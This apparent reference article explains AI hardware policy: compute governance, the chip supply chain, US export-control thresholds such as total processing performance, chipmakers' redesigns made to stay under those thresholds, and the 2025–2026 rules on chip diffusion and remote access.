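# AI hardware policy: how governments influence when and where advanced AI chips are made and used

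## What AI hardware policy is and how the idea arose

AI hardware policy is the use of law, public money and technical standards to influence how many advanced AI chips companies make, where the chips go, when they arrive and who may use them. The phrase comes up near the end of *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a May 2020 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. Arden Koehler asked Hernandez, a research scientist at OpenAI, whether someone could do good by working on AI hardware. She worried that succeeding at a chip company would mainly speed hardware up and leave less time for safety research. She then suggested a route that seemed less risky, "AI hardware policy", which she called "not really a named field right now". She meant working with governments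 or other bodies that might regulate AI hardware or create incentives for it to advance at the right times and in the right places.

Hernandez thought hardware expertise was "worth quite a bit", and he most wanted forecasts from people who had built chips for a long time. He had not seen anyone with that background working in policy, but he guessed that such people could become very useful there and that it would be reasonable for some to start. He called this "pretty speculative" and said he knew less about it than about forecasting. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum credits Koehler's description to Hernandez, which makes an interviewer's question look like an OpenAI researcher's proposal.

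The idea is a little older than "compute governance", the name researchers now tend to use for it. "Compute" means computing power and, by extension, the hardware that supplies it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), the fullest statement of the case for acting on hardware, lists Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, among the first to recognise its importance. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* counted only 10 to 20 people working full-time on compute governance with a focus on existential risk in mid-2023. Governments had already begun to act by then. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI.

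Rules on AI models are separate from hardware policy, although a single document can contain both. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This was a rule on models, even though it used computing power to determine which ones it covered. The order also set hardware policy by requiring owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

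Semiconductor policy is much broader than AI hardware policy. It also covers the chips in cars, phones and power supplies, and its usual aims are jobs and secure supply. Most of those chips don't affect who can train an advanced AI model, so the American export controls of 2022 targeted data-center chips and made exceptions for consumer-grade ones. A factory subsidy is part of both kinds of policy when the factory can make advanced AI chips.

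### How a chip reaches a data center

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training a model (adjusting it on large amounts of data) and for inference (running the finished model for users). Companies install these chips in servers, which are computers that people use over a network. One Nvidia server, the DGX H100, holds eight H100 chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster is a set of servers joined by fast links so they can work on one job together, and a data center is the building that supplies them with power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip cluster at Amazon's cloud business. That many chips would fill 2,500 DGX H100 servers, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking.

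Nvidia's B300 chip was bringing in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, while the older H100's share had fallen below a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Sastry and colleagues estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI developers buy. That figure leaves out the chips that cloud companies design for their own use, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and attributes this to its TPUs.

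Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. According to 80,000 Hours, a generator inside an EUV machine ejects 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and a laser hits each droplet twice, first to shape it and then to turn it into plasma. The plasma gives off ultraviolet light, which a series of very smooth mirrors directs onto the wafer. Each machine is about the size of a living room and costs about $150 million. As of February 2024, ASML in the Netherlands was the only company that made them, according to Sastry and colleagues.

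The dominant foundry is TSMC, of Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% of a broader market in 2026, one that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Neither figure is specific to AI chips, where TSMC's position is even stronger. According to Sastry and colleagues, it makes the large majority of the most advanced ones.

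A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so the B300 needs high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build in stacks and place right beside the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives their rounded second-quarter revenue shares as 50% for SK hynix and 33% for Samsung, both Korean, and 18% for Micron, which is American. SK hynix had held 58% a quarter earlier, so shares can shift quickly even among so few suppliers.

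Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base. TSMC leads here too, with a process it calls CoWoS, and Zeng reports that the company has raised its monthly CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers. Even so, the trade site SemiMedia reports that the packaging firms ASE and SPIL were taking overflow orders for AI chips in the third quarter of 2025.

The finished chip then goes into a server, most likely in a data center owned by a large cloud or internet company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Its best guess is that three of the best-known AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together owned or rented the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips, out of roughly 16 million in operation.

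### Why compute might be governable

Sastry and colleagues base their case on two claims, the first of which is that compute matters. The amount used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years. The amount of compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. Whoever influences the supply of chips therefore has some influence over which models get built.

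Their second claim is that a government could act on compute, because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute high on all four properties, algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and human talent low on quantifiability. They attach caveats to each property, which later writers have pursued further. The authors did not agree among themselves on which policies, if any, would be desirable.

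A large cluster is detectable because it fills an industrial building, draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes and needs permits before construction begins. Sastry and colleagues concede that some owners might hide one underground or inside another facility. A satellite photograph also cannot distinguish a data center doing AI work from one hosting websites. The more serious difficulty is that a developer may not need one large site. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they need to be in one place, connected by very fast links. Newer algorithms let groups of chips exchange results less often, so the groups can be at distant sites with slower connections.

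Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of training a model on separate groups of machines, which policy discussions often conflate. A company may spread a training run over several of its own clusters, or a community of volunteers may pool their machines. Either could make training harder to notice and shut down, and a developer could deliberately split its hardware to stay below a reporting limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models how efficiently developers could avoid the limit this way with different types and numbers of processors, and which countermeasures might catch them.

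Meanwhile, the hardware has become more conspicuous. The Decoder cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, and ownership figures show that five well-known companies hold more of these chips than before. Most of the world's chips therefore remain detectable, though any particular training run has become harder to detect. This is less of a problem for policies that depend on knowing where chips are than for those that depend on spotting forbidden training, so Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain relevant.

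AI chips are **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Two users also cannot use the same computing time. Published ideas are harder to restrict, and Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

The weakness of this argument is that whoever holds the chips decides who can use them, and may be willing to rent to anyone. A control on shipping chips to a country does not by itself stop a company there from using the same chips in a data center abroad. Sastry and colleagues described proposals to close this gap by having cloud providers identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released an interim rule on remote access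 to advanced chips in November 2026, four years after the first broad controls. The need for this rule supports the objection, but the rule also depends on the original premise that chip holders can exclude users, since a cloud provider can cut a customer off.

Hardware controls are also limited in what they can achieve after a model has spread. Once a developer publishes a model, or a thief copies it, even people denied the chips used to train it can run it on far less hardware than its training took. This has not changed since 2024.

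**Quantifiability.** Chips can be counted, and each has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. It is harder to infer what a model can do from the amount of compute used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways around a limit on training compute. A developer can use more compute when the model answers, for instance by having it reason at length or by choosing the best of many attempts. It can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). It can also fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a rule identifying dangerous use by the compute it consumes would also become less effective over time, because the compute needed for such use falls too.

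The compute needed for a given AI capability falls each year, but how fast is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 10²⁵ at the slow end of the range and about 3 × 10²² at the fast end. The slower rate would still leave training to large clusters, but the faster one would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,600, and the model would have fallen below a regulator's fixed limit long before then. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

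This seems to me the most damaging objection to the four properties, and there was evidence for it from the start. The introduction to the 2020 interview reported that algorithms had become 25 times more efficient since 2012. The objection is weaker against policies that aim at relative advantage. A better algorithm helps both the owner of a thousand chips and the owner of a hundred thousand, so a country short of chips may stay behind one with more, even as both become more capable.

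Chips are easy to count in principle, but the companies that sell them mostly do not publish the numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its sales figures are estimates, often with significant uncertainty, and that it infers Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue. To work out who owns the chips, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates, financial disclosures, capital spending and its own study of data centers. Its estimate that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 starts from about 20 million sold and assumes that a chip takes three months to come into use. A government could demand better data than these public estimates.

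So few firms operate at each stage of the chip supply chain that a government can influence most of the world's advanced chips by regulating a handful of companies. Critics reply that controls may undo this concentration by giving the excluded country a reason to build its own industry. In 2023 they pointed to a fairly advanced chip that a Chinese manufacturer had made for Huawei phones. Others answered that China had been pursuing independence in chipmaking long before the 2022 controls, so the controls could not have caused the effort, though they may have affected its pace.

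Since 2024 the foundry stage has become more concentrated. *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025. It was 72.5% in mid-2026. SMIC's share was 5.3% in 2025 and has barely changed. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought chips made with the newest manufacturing process, known as 2-nanometre, to market before TSMC. Those chips were processors for laptops and phones, however, and by the third quarter 2-nanometre production already supplied 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). The location of chip factories is changing faster than their ownership, as TSMC is building about 20 factories around the world.

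China has made more progress in ordinary memory. *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the Chinese firm CXMT at 9% of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. That experience is relevant to high-bandwidth memory, which is made from stacked DRAM, but the market-share figures for high-bandwidth memory still show no visible share for a Chinese supplier. Chip design has become less concentrated, unlike manufacturing, as Google and Amazon build up large stocks of their own chips. A government that acted on one design company would now miss many chips, whereas one that could act on TSMC would miss very few. No single government has all the relevant firms under its own law, though. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and most of the memory is Korean, so the concentration is useful mainly to countries that can agree with one another.

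### The levers

Governments, and in one case a private institute standing in for them, already use all the main instruments of AI hardware policy.

| Lever | What it does | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Limits who may buy or use advanced chips | The BIS rule on remote access, released in November 2026 |
| Delay | Slows a rival's ability to make or obtain advanced chips | US controls on exports of chipmaking machines to China, which began in October 2022 |
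| Subsidise | Pays companies to build chip factories in a chosen place | The US and EU CHIPS Acts, worth about $50 billion each according to Sastry and colleagues |
| Site | Influences where data centers stand and who gets time on them | EuroHPC, the EU's programme of publicly funded supercomputers |
| Track | Establishes where chips are and who owns them | Epoch AI's public estimates of the chips held by the largest owners |
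| Standardise | Gives regulators and manufacturers common measures and technical requirements | Total processing performance, the BIS measure of a chip's computing power |

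## Deciding which chips a rule covers

A seller, a customs officer and a data center owner all need to know whether a rule on advanced AI chips applies to the chip in front of them. US regulators settle this mainly with a number, total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

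MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The computation in AI models consists largely of this step. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the step as two operations. Anyone with a datasheet can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

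Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and half as many 16-bit ones, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 or 989.5 × 16, which is 15,832 either way. Where the formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the higher speeds that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" models, where the chip skips zeros.

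The table applies the formula to manufacturers' published speeds, some of which are rounded. *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide to the January 2026 rule by the data-center company Introl, gives the same results for the H200 and MI325X.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second × bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
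| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 × 16 | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 × 8 | at least 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 × 16 | 12,800 | 3,200 |

The B300 is especially fast at 4-bit operations, which push its TPP above 50,000. Huawei's chip reaches about four-fifths of the H100's score. TPP is based on peak speed, and a chip with poor software or slow links will fall further short of its peak than a rival with the same TPP.

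### Memory bandwidth and performance density

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, yet the H200 is the better chip for running models because its memory is 43% faster. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that at most 48 times a second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. The limit for the H200 is 69 tokens a second. For the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, it is 57, even though the chip has only 15% of the H100's TPP.

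This is the extreme case, because operators usually serve many users at once. Each reading of the parameters then yields a token for every user, so processing speed matters more. Training also does a lot of arithmetic per reading. A limit on TPP alone is therefore reasonable for training chips but poor for chips that run models.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS introduced this measure in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that buyers could otherwise match a restricted chip by combining a larger number of smaller ones. If Nvidia divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under a limit of 4,800, but its density would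 still be about 19.4.

Splitting a chip into small enough pieces would still avoid the density limits, because BIS applies them only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten equal pieces of an H100 would score 1,583 each, just below that threshold. A designer can also lower a chip's density by disabling processing power without shrinking the die. Much of the H20's processing power is disabled, so its density is only 2.9 even though its die is as large as the H100's.

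### Thresholds and redesigned chips

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) set the agency's first thresholds. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it had both the equivalent of a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 was just above the processing threshold and exactly at the interconnect threshold.

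The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, slowing its links to make the H800. Both kept the processing speed of the originals, so Chinese developers lost little beyond some efficiency in large clusters.

A year later BIS removed the interconnect condition. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that condition, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The new top tier covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. The A800 and H800 were both in this tier. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. According to Export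 Compliance Daily, BIS wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 limit. Its density of 2.9 was also below 3.2, the level at which the rule would have covered it despite its lower TPP. BIS had written the limits with training in mind and set none on memory bandwidth. Nvidia built the H20 for running models and gave it faster memory than the H100's.

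BIS had been responding to Nvidia's chip designs for two and a half years when, in April 2025, it closed this gap with a letter telling the company that the H20 needed a licence too. The government agreed to grant licences a few months later.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) keeps the 2023 limits for determining which chips need a licence. BIS will now consider those chips for China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names the H200 and MI325X as examples. The MI325X is within about 1% of the TPP limit, so BIS seems to have set that limit to include it.

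BIS also gave chipmakers less to gain from redesigning their chips. Only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule qualify, which excludes any later model made specially for China. The definition of memory bandwidth is also hard to design around, because it covers memory inside and outside the chip's package and requires manufacturers to count any memory traffic they have not already counted as interconnect.

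### Why every threshold weakens

A TPP limit is based on a chip's hardware, but the danger that worries the regulator comes from what people do with the chip. Even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, the slow end of the estimates in the previous section, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 could after two years do work that once required a TPP of 14,400, close to that of an H100. The chip's own TPP would not have changed, so the regulator's licensing data would not show the gain.

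Buyers can get a similar effect without waiting by linking weaker chips. Seven H20s have slightly more combined TPP than one H100. Buyers pay for more silicon, electricity and cabling, and lose some performance because the chips spend time exchanging results. Huawei makes this trade-off in its CloudMatrix 384 system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips for a combined TPP of about 4.9 million, roughly equal to that of 310 H100s.

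The 2022 interconnect condition was meant to make it harder to join chips together, and the performance density limit makes it more expensive, but neither prevents it. The training methods described in the previous section need less communication between chips, which further reduces the disadvantage of joining them. For running models, there may be hardly any disadvantage if the model fits on one chip or a small group, because chips serving different users don't have to exchange data.

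Better algorithms weaken a rule less if it is meant only to keep a rival behind, since both sides gain from them. But a government that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower its limit year after year as algorithms improve, and would soon be regulating ordinary computers.

### Choosing a type of threshold

A fixed threshold is the easiest to apply. The seller can tell whether a chip is covered by reading its datasheet and doing one or two calculations. Even so, the 2022 rule drew 43 sets of comments on 78 topics. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and another that companies would have to check tens of millions of items. BIS rejected the first complaint in its 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, but simplified the calculation.

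Chips are harder to classify at the foundry, which may receive a design from a company it barely knows and have no independent datasheet for it. BIS therefore tells foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-center chip. One way to rebut this presumption is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. An H100 has 80 billion. BIS expected its foundry rule to bring 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions.

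A fixed threshold is visibly failing when new products cluster just below it, as the H20 did, or when consumer chips begin to exceed it. The 2023 rule covered some high-end gaming chips, as CSET notes, and excluded others, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, because BIS exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers only if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300. BIS allowed exporters of such cards to give notice instead of applying for a full licence, but Nvidia chose to release a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under 4,800.

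A threshold that moves with the frontier avoids catching consumer chips, but somebody has to decide when and how far to move it. The United States rated computers for export with one formula from 1991 to 2006, repeatedly raising the limit as ordinary machines caught up, and replaced the formula after processor designs had changed. A timetable published in advance takes less work to run than repeated decisions. BIS used one in its foundry rule, under which the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has since narrowed these allowances for chips from designers it has not approved or authorised.

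Raising the limit lets the excluded country buy better chips every year while keeping the ones it bought earlier. If the regulator forgets to raise it, the rule fails in the same way as a fixed threshold. A rising share of leading chips that need no licence is a sign that the regulator is raising the limit too readily.

**A named list** needs no formula, and a customs officer can apply it by reading a label. But the agency has to study every new product, and it always acts after the launch. A company can also change a chip and keep the name. In January 2026, evidently with this in mind, BIS required exporters to explain any change to a model's specifications and to have an independent American laboratory test a sample of each shipment. It expected 100 more licence applications a year, with about half an hour of paperwork each. That estimate does not include the laboratory's fee.

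A rule can use numerical limits to pick out specific chips almost as precisely as a list would. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25% US tariff on certain chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth within set limits. The H200's TPP is near the middle of that range. With a range this narrow, the government doesn't have to name a company's product, but a modest redesign that raised or lowered a chip's specifications would take it out of the range.

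A limit on aggregate TPP directly addresses the practice of joining many weak chips together, since a thousand weak chips can add up to the same TPP as a few hundred strong ones. BIS's November 2026 remote access rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, for data centers serving companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. In January 2026, BIS also capped the combined TPP of any chip model exported to China at half of what the seller had shipped to American customers.

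This kind of limit takes the most work to administer. A datasheet shows a chip's TPP but not who is using it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of a data center's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. A data center that was exempt when its chips arrived may need a licence later if its customers change. Operators also have to work out which of their sites count as linked. Morrison Foerster considers the method of adding up computing power a key issue for companies to raise with BIS.

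Failures of a limit on a customer's total computing use are also the hardest to notice. If a customer splits its work among several unconnected providers, or rents through companies with no visible tie to it, no suspicious product appears on the market. The total in each provider's records would be well below the limit.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, uses two thresholds to decide which chips it covers. The December 2025 draft had only one, which would have put any chip at least as capable as the H20 under congressional oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). By the time a House committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026, it had one threshold for requiring a licence and another for prohibiting exports to countries of concern, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign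 Affairs* (2026). There was a precedent in 2023, when BIS separated the most powerful data-center chips from weaker ones, as described in Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023).

The April text, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), sets the lower level close to the existing BIS limits and adds a limit on memory bandwidth, the measure missing from the rules that did not catch the H20. A data-center chip is "covered" if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes a second, whatever its TPP. It becomes "restricted" at a TPP of 21,000, or at a performance density of 21 if its TPP is at least 1,600. The H200's density of 19.4 is just below the restricted level, while the B300's TPP is well above it. Under the June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), BIS would have to refuse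 every licence for a restricted chip going to a country of concern.

Both versions contain a clause against redesign, which restricts chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 at much lower levels, starting at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia could therefore seek a licence for the old H200 but not for a new chip with half its processing power. A successor to the H20 would need a licence but could still avoid the ban, because the clause doesn't limit memory bandwidth. The definitions also leave it unclear whether a modified H200 would count as a new chip.

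Two levels let officials spend their time on the cases in between, but each of those cases would take a lot of work. For each licence, BIS would have to send Congress the application, four certifications with the analysis behind them and a technical assessment, and then wait at least 30 days. BIS also could not change the numbers until two years after the government submits a national AI strategy. If officials spotted another chip like the H20 before then, they might have to let it be sold or refuse licences one at a time.

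The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes, and that it would block sales of B300-generation chips to China for at least 18 months.

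## Deciding where chips may go and who may use them

The thresholds in the previous section determine which chips are covered, and a second set of rules determines which sales of those chips need a licence. An exporter can normally send an H100 to Germany or Japan without one. Since November 2026, sending the same chip to Thailand has required a licence unless the buyer is American-owned.

### How an export licence works

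Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes, an exporter must answer the same questions for every sale. A server maker that wants to send H100 servers to a data center in Malaysia, for example, starts by classifying the item. Advanced AI chips are classified under number 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

The exporter next checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) explains that since 2023 exporting these items to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 has required a licence, unless the country also belongs to certain groups of allies. Group D:5 consists of the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Malaysia is in none of the three groups, so until November 2026 the exporter could go on to the next question.

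Whether a chip export needs a licence depends partly on who will use the chips. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all American goods. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, has also needed a licence for advanced chips, even if its own office is in another country. BIS repeated this rule in guidance in May 2026, according to Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026).

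Even if a buyer has no link to an embargoed country, an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the buyer plans a use BIS restricts, such as work on weapons. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), knowledge in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

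If any answer calls for a licence and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under its published review policy, BIS may lean towards approval, presume denial or decide case by case. The January 2026 change for the H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review, altered only the review policy.

Licence conditions can extend well beyond the buyer. BIS's January terms for H200-class chips (Federal Register, 2026) require the final recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Exporters must also show that orders for China will not divert production from American customers.

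The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. An in-country transfer can therefore happen without anyone moving the chip, and much of the remote access rule depends on this.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

BIS can require a licence to ship a chip even if the chip never enters the United States. For example, it can require one when TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and another Taiwanese company builds it into a server and ships it to Malaysia.

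One basis for this is American content. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product generally comes under the regulations if at least 25% of it is American, or 10% for sanctioned destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

The foreign direct product rule goes further by covering products because of the technology used to make them, even if they have no American parts. An American design, American design software, or manufacturing equipment designed in the United States can be enough, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. Nvidia's chips have American designs. BIS applies a version of the rule for advanced computing worldwide, and a chip it covers remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a board or server, as National Law Review notes.

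The United States can claim jurisdiction over foreign data center operators more easily than it can enforce its rules against them. A Malaysian operator with no business in the United States may never pay an American fine, but it will probably want more Nvidia chips next year, and BIS can refuse them. The remote access rule's warning that existing operators may "face future export restrictions" depends on this power. The warning would be less effective if Huawei could offer foreign data centers comparable chips in large numbers.

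### Three ways to divide chips between countries

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the most ambitious attempt to decide in advance how much computing power each country could have. It revised the chip controls and added a control on the unpublished weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced models. It put countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could buy chips for use in those countries with few restrictions, while exports to arms-embargoed countries remained blocked. Each country in the middle tier, which included India, Poland and Switzerland, had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year needed no licence and did not count against the quota.

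Large cloud companies could build beyond the quotas if BIS approved them, but they had to follow rules on how they spread their chips. One condition, according to CustomsMobile, an unofficial copy of the regulations, was that a company from an allied country could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied tier. It also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries.

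A quota limits the total computing power a country can hold, so BIS doesn't need to know who uses each chip. But because it doesn't distinguish between users, it restricts a Polish hospital's supplier as well as a front company for a Chinese developer. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies.

Government-to-government deals replaced the Diffusion Rule. In the same month, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At more than 50,000 TPP a chip, each company's allowance was over 1.7 billion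 TPP, more than twice the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given its whole country.

The American AI exports programme, which President Trump established by executive order in July 2025, promotes the sale of American AI abroad. The Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, including chips, data centers, models and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans and diplomatic help. The packages must still comply with export controls, so the programme influences which countries receive good offers but does not change which destinations require an export licence.

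A deal lets the government ask for things that a general rule could not require, such as a particular company's promise to guard its chips or invest in the United States. But a country without a deal cannot know what it would have to offer, and outsiders cannot check conditions that the governments keep private.

The remote access rule of November 2026 abandons country quotas and is mainly concerned with the customer.

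| Design | What it limits | Who can get more | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Total computing power in each middle-tier country | Companies that BIS approves and countries that sign an agreement | Accurate counts of the chips in each country |
| Gulf agreements | Chips for named companies | Whoever the two governments agree on | The terms of each deal and the buyer's compliance |
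| Remote access rule | Computing power that data centers supply to companies from embargoed countries | Applicants that BIS approves case by case | Knowing who the final customer is |

### What the remote access rule requires

Earlier controls helped create the business that this rule regulates. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips after BIS restricted sales to China. In October 2023, BIS prohibited unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not expressly say whether this covered renting computing time to such a company, and many data centers acted as if it did not.

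The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". Its main provision, the new section 744.24, requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement covers data centers anywhere outside the United States, including American-owned ones.

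The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two buildings on the same network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities whose connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

The rule also covers customers who act for someone else. Even if a Singaporean developer has no Chinese owner, its use of a data center counts if it is training a model for a Chinese company, helping to train one, or merely providing models to such a company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that exporters will have to investigate their customers more thoroughly.

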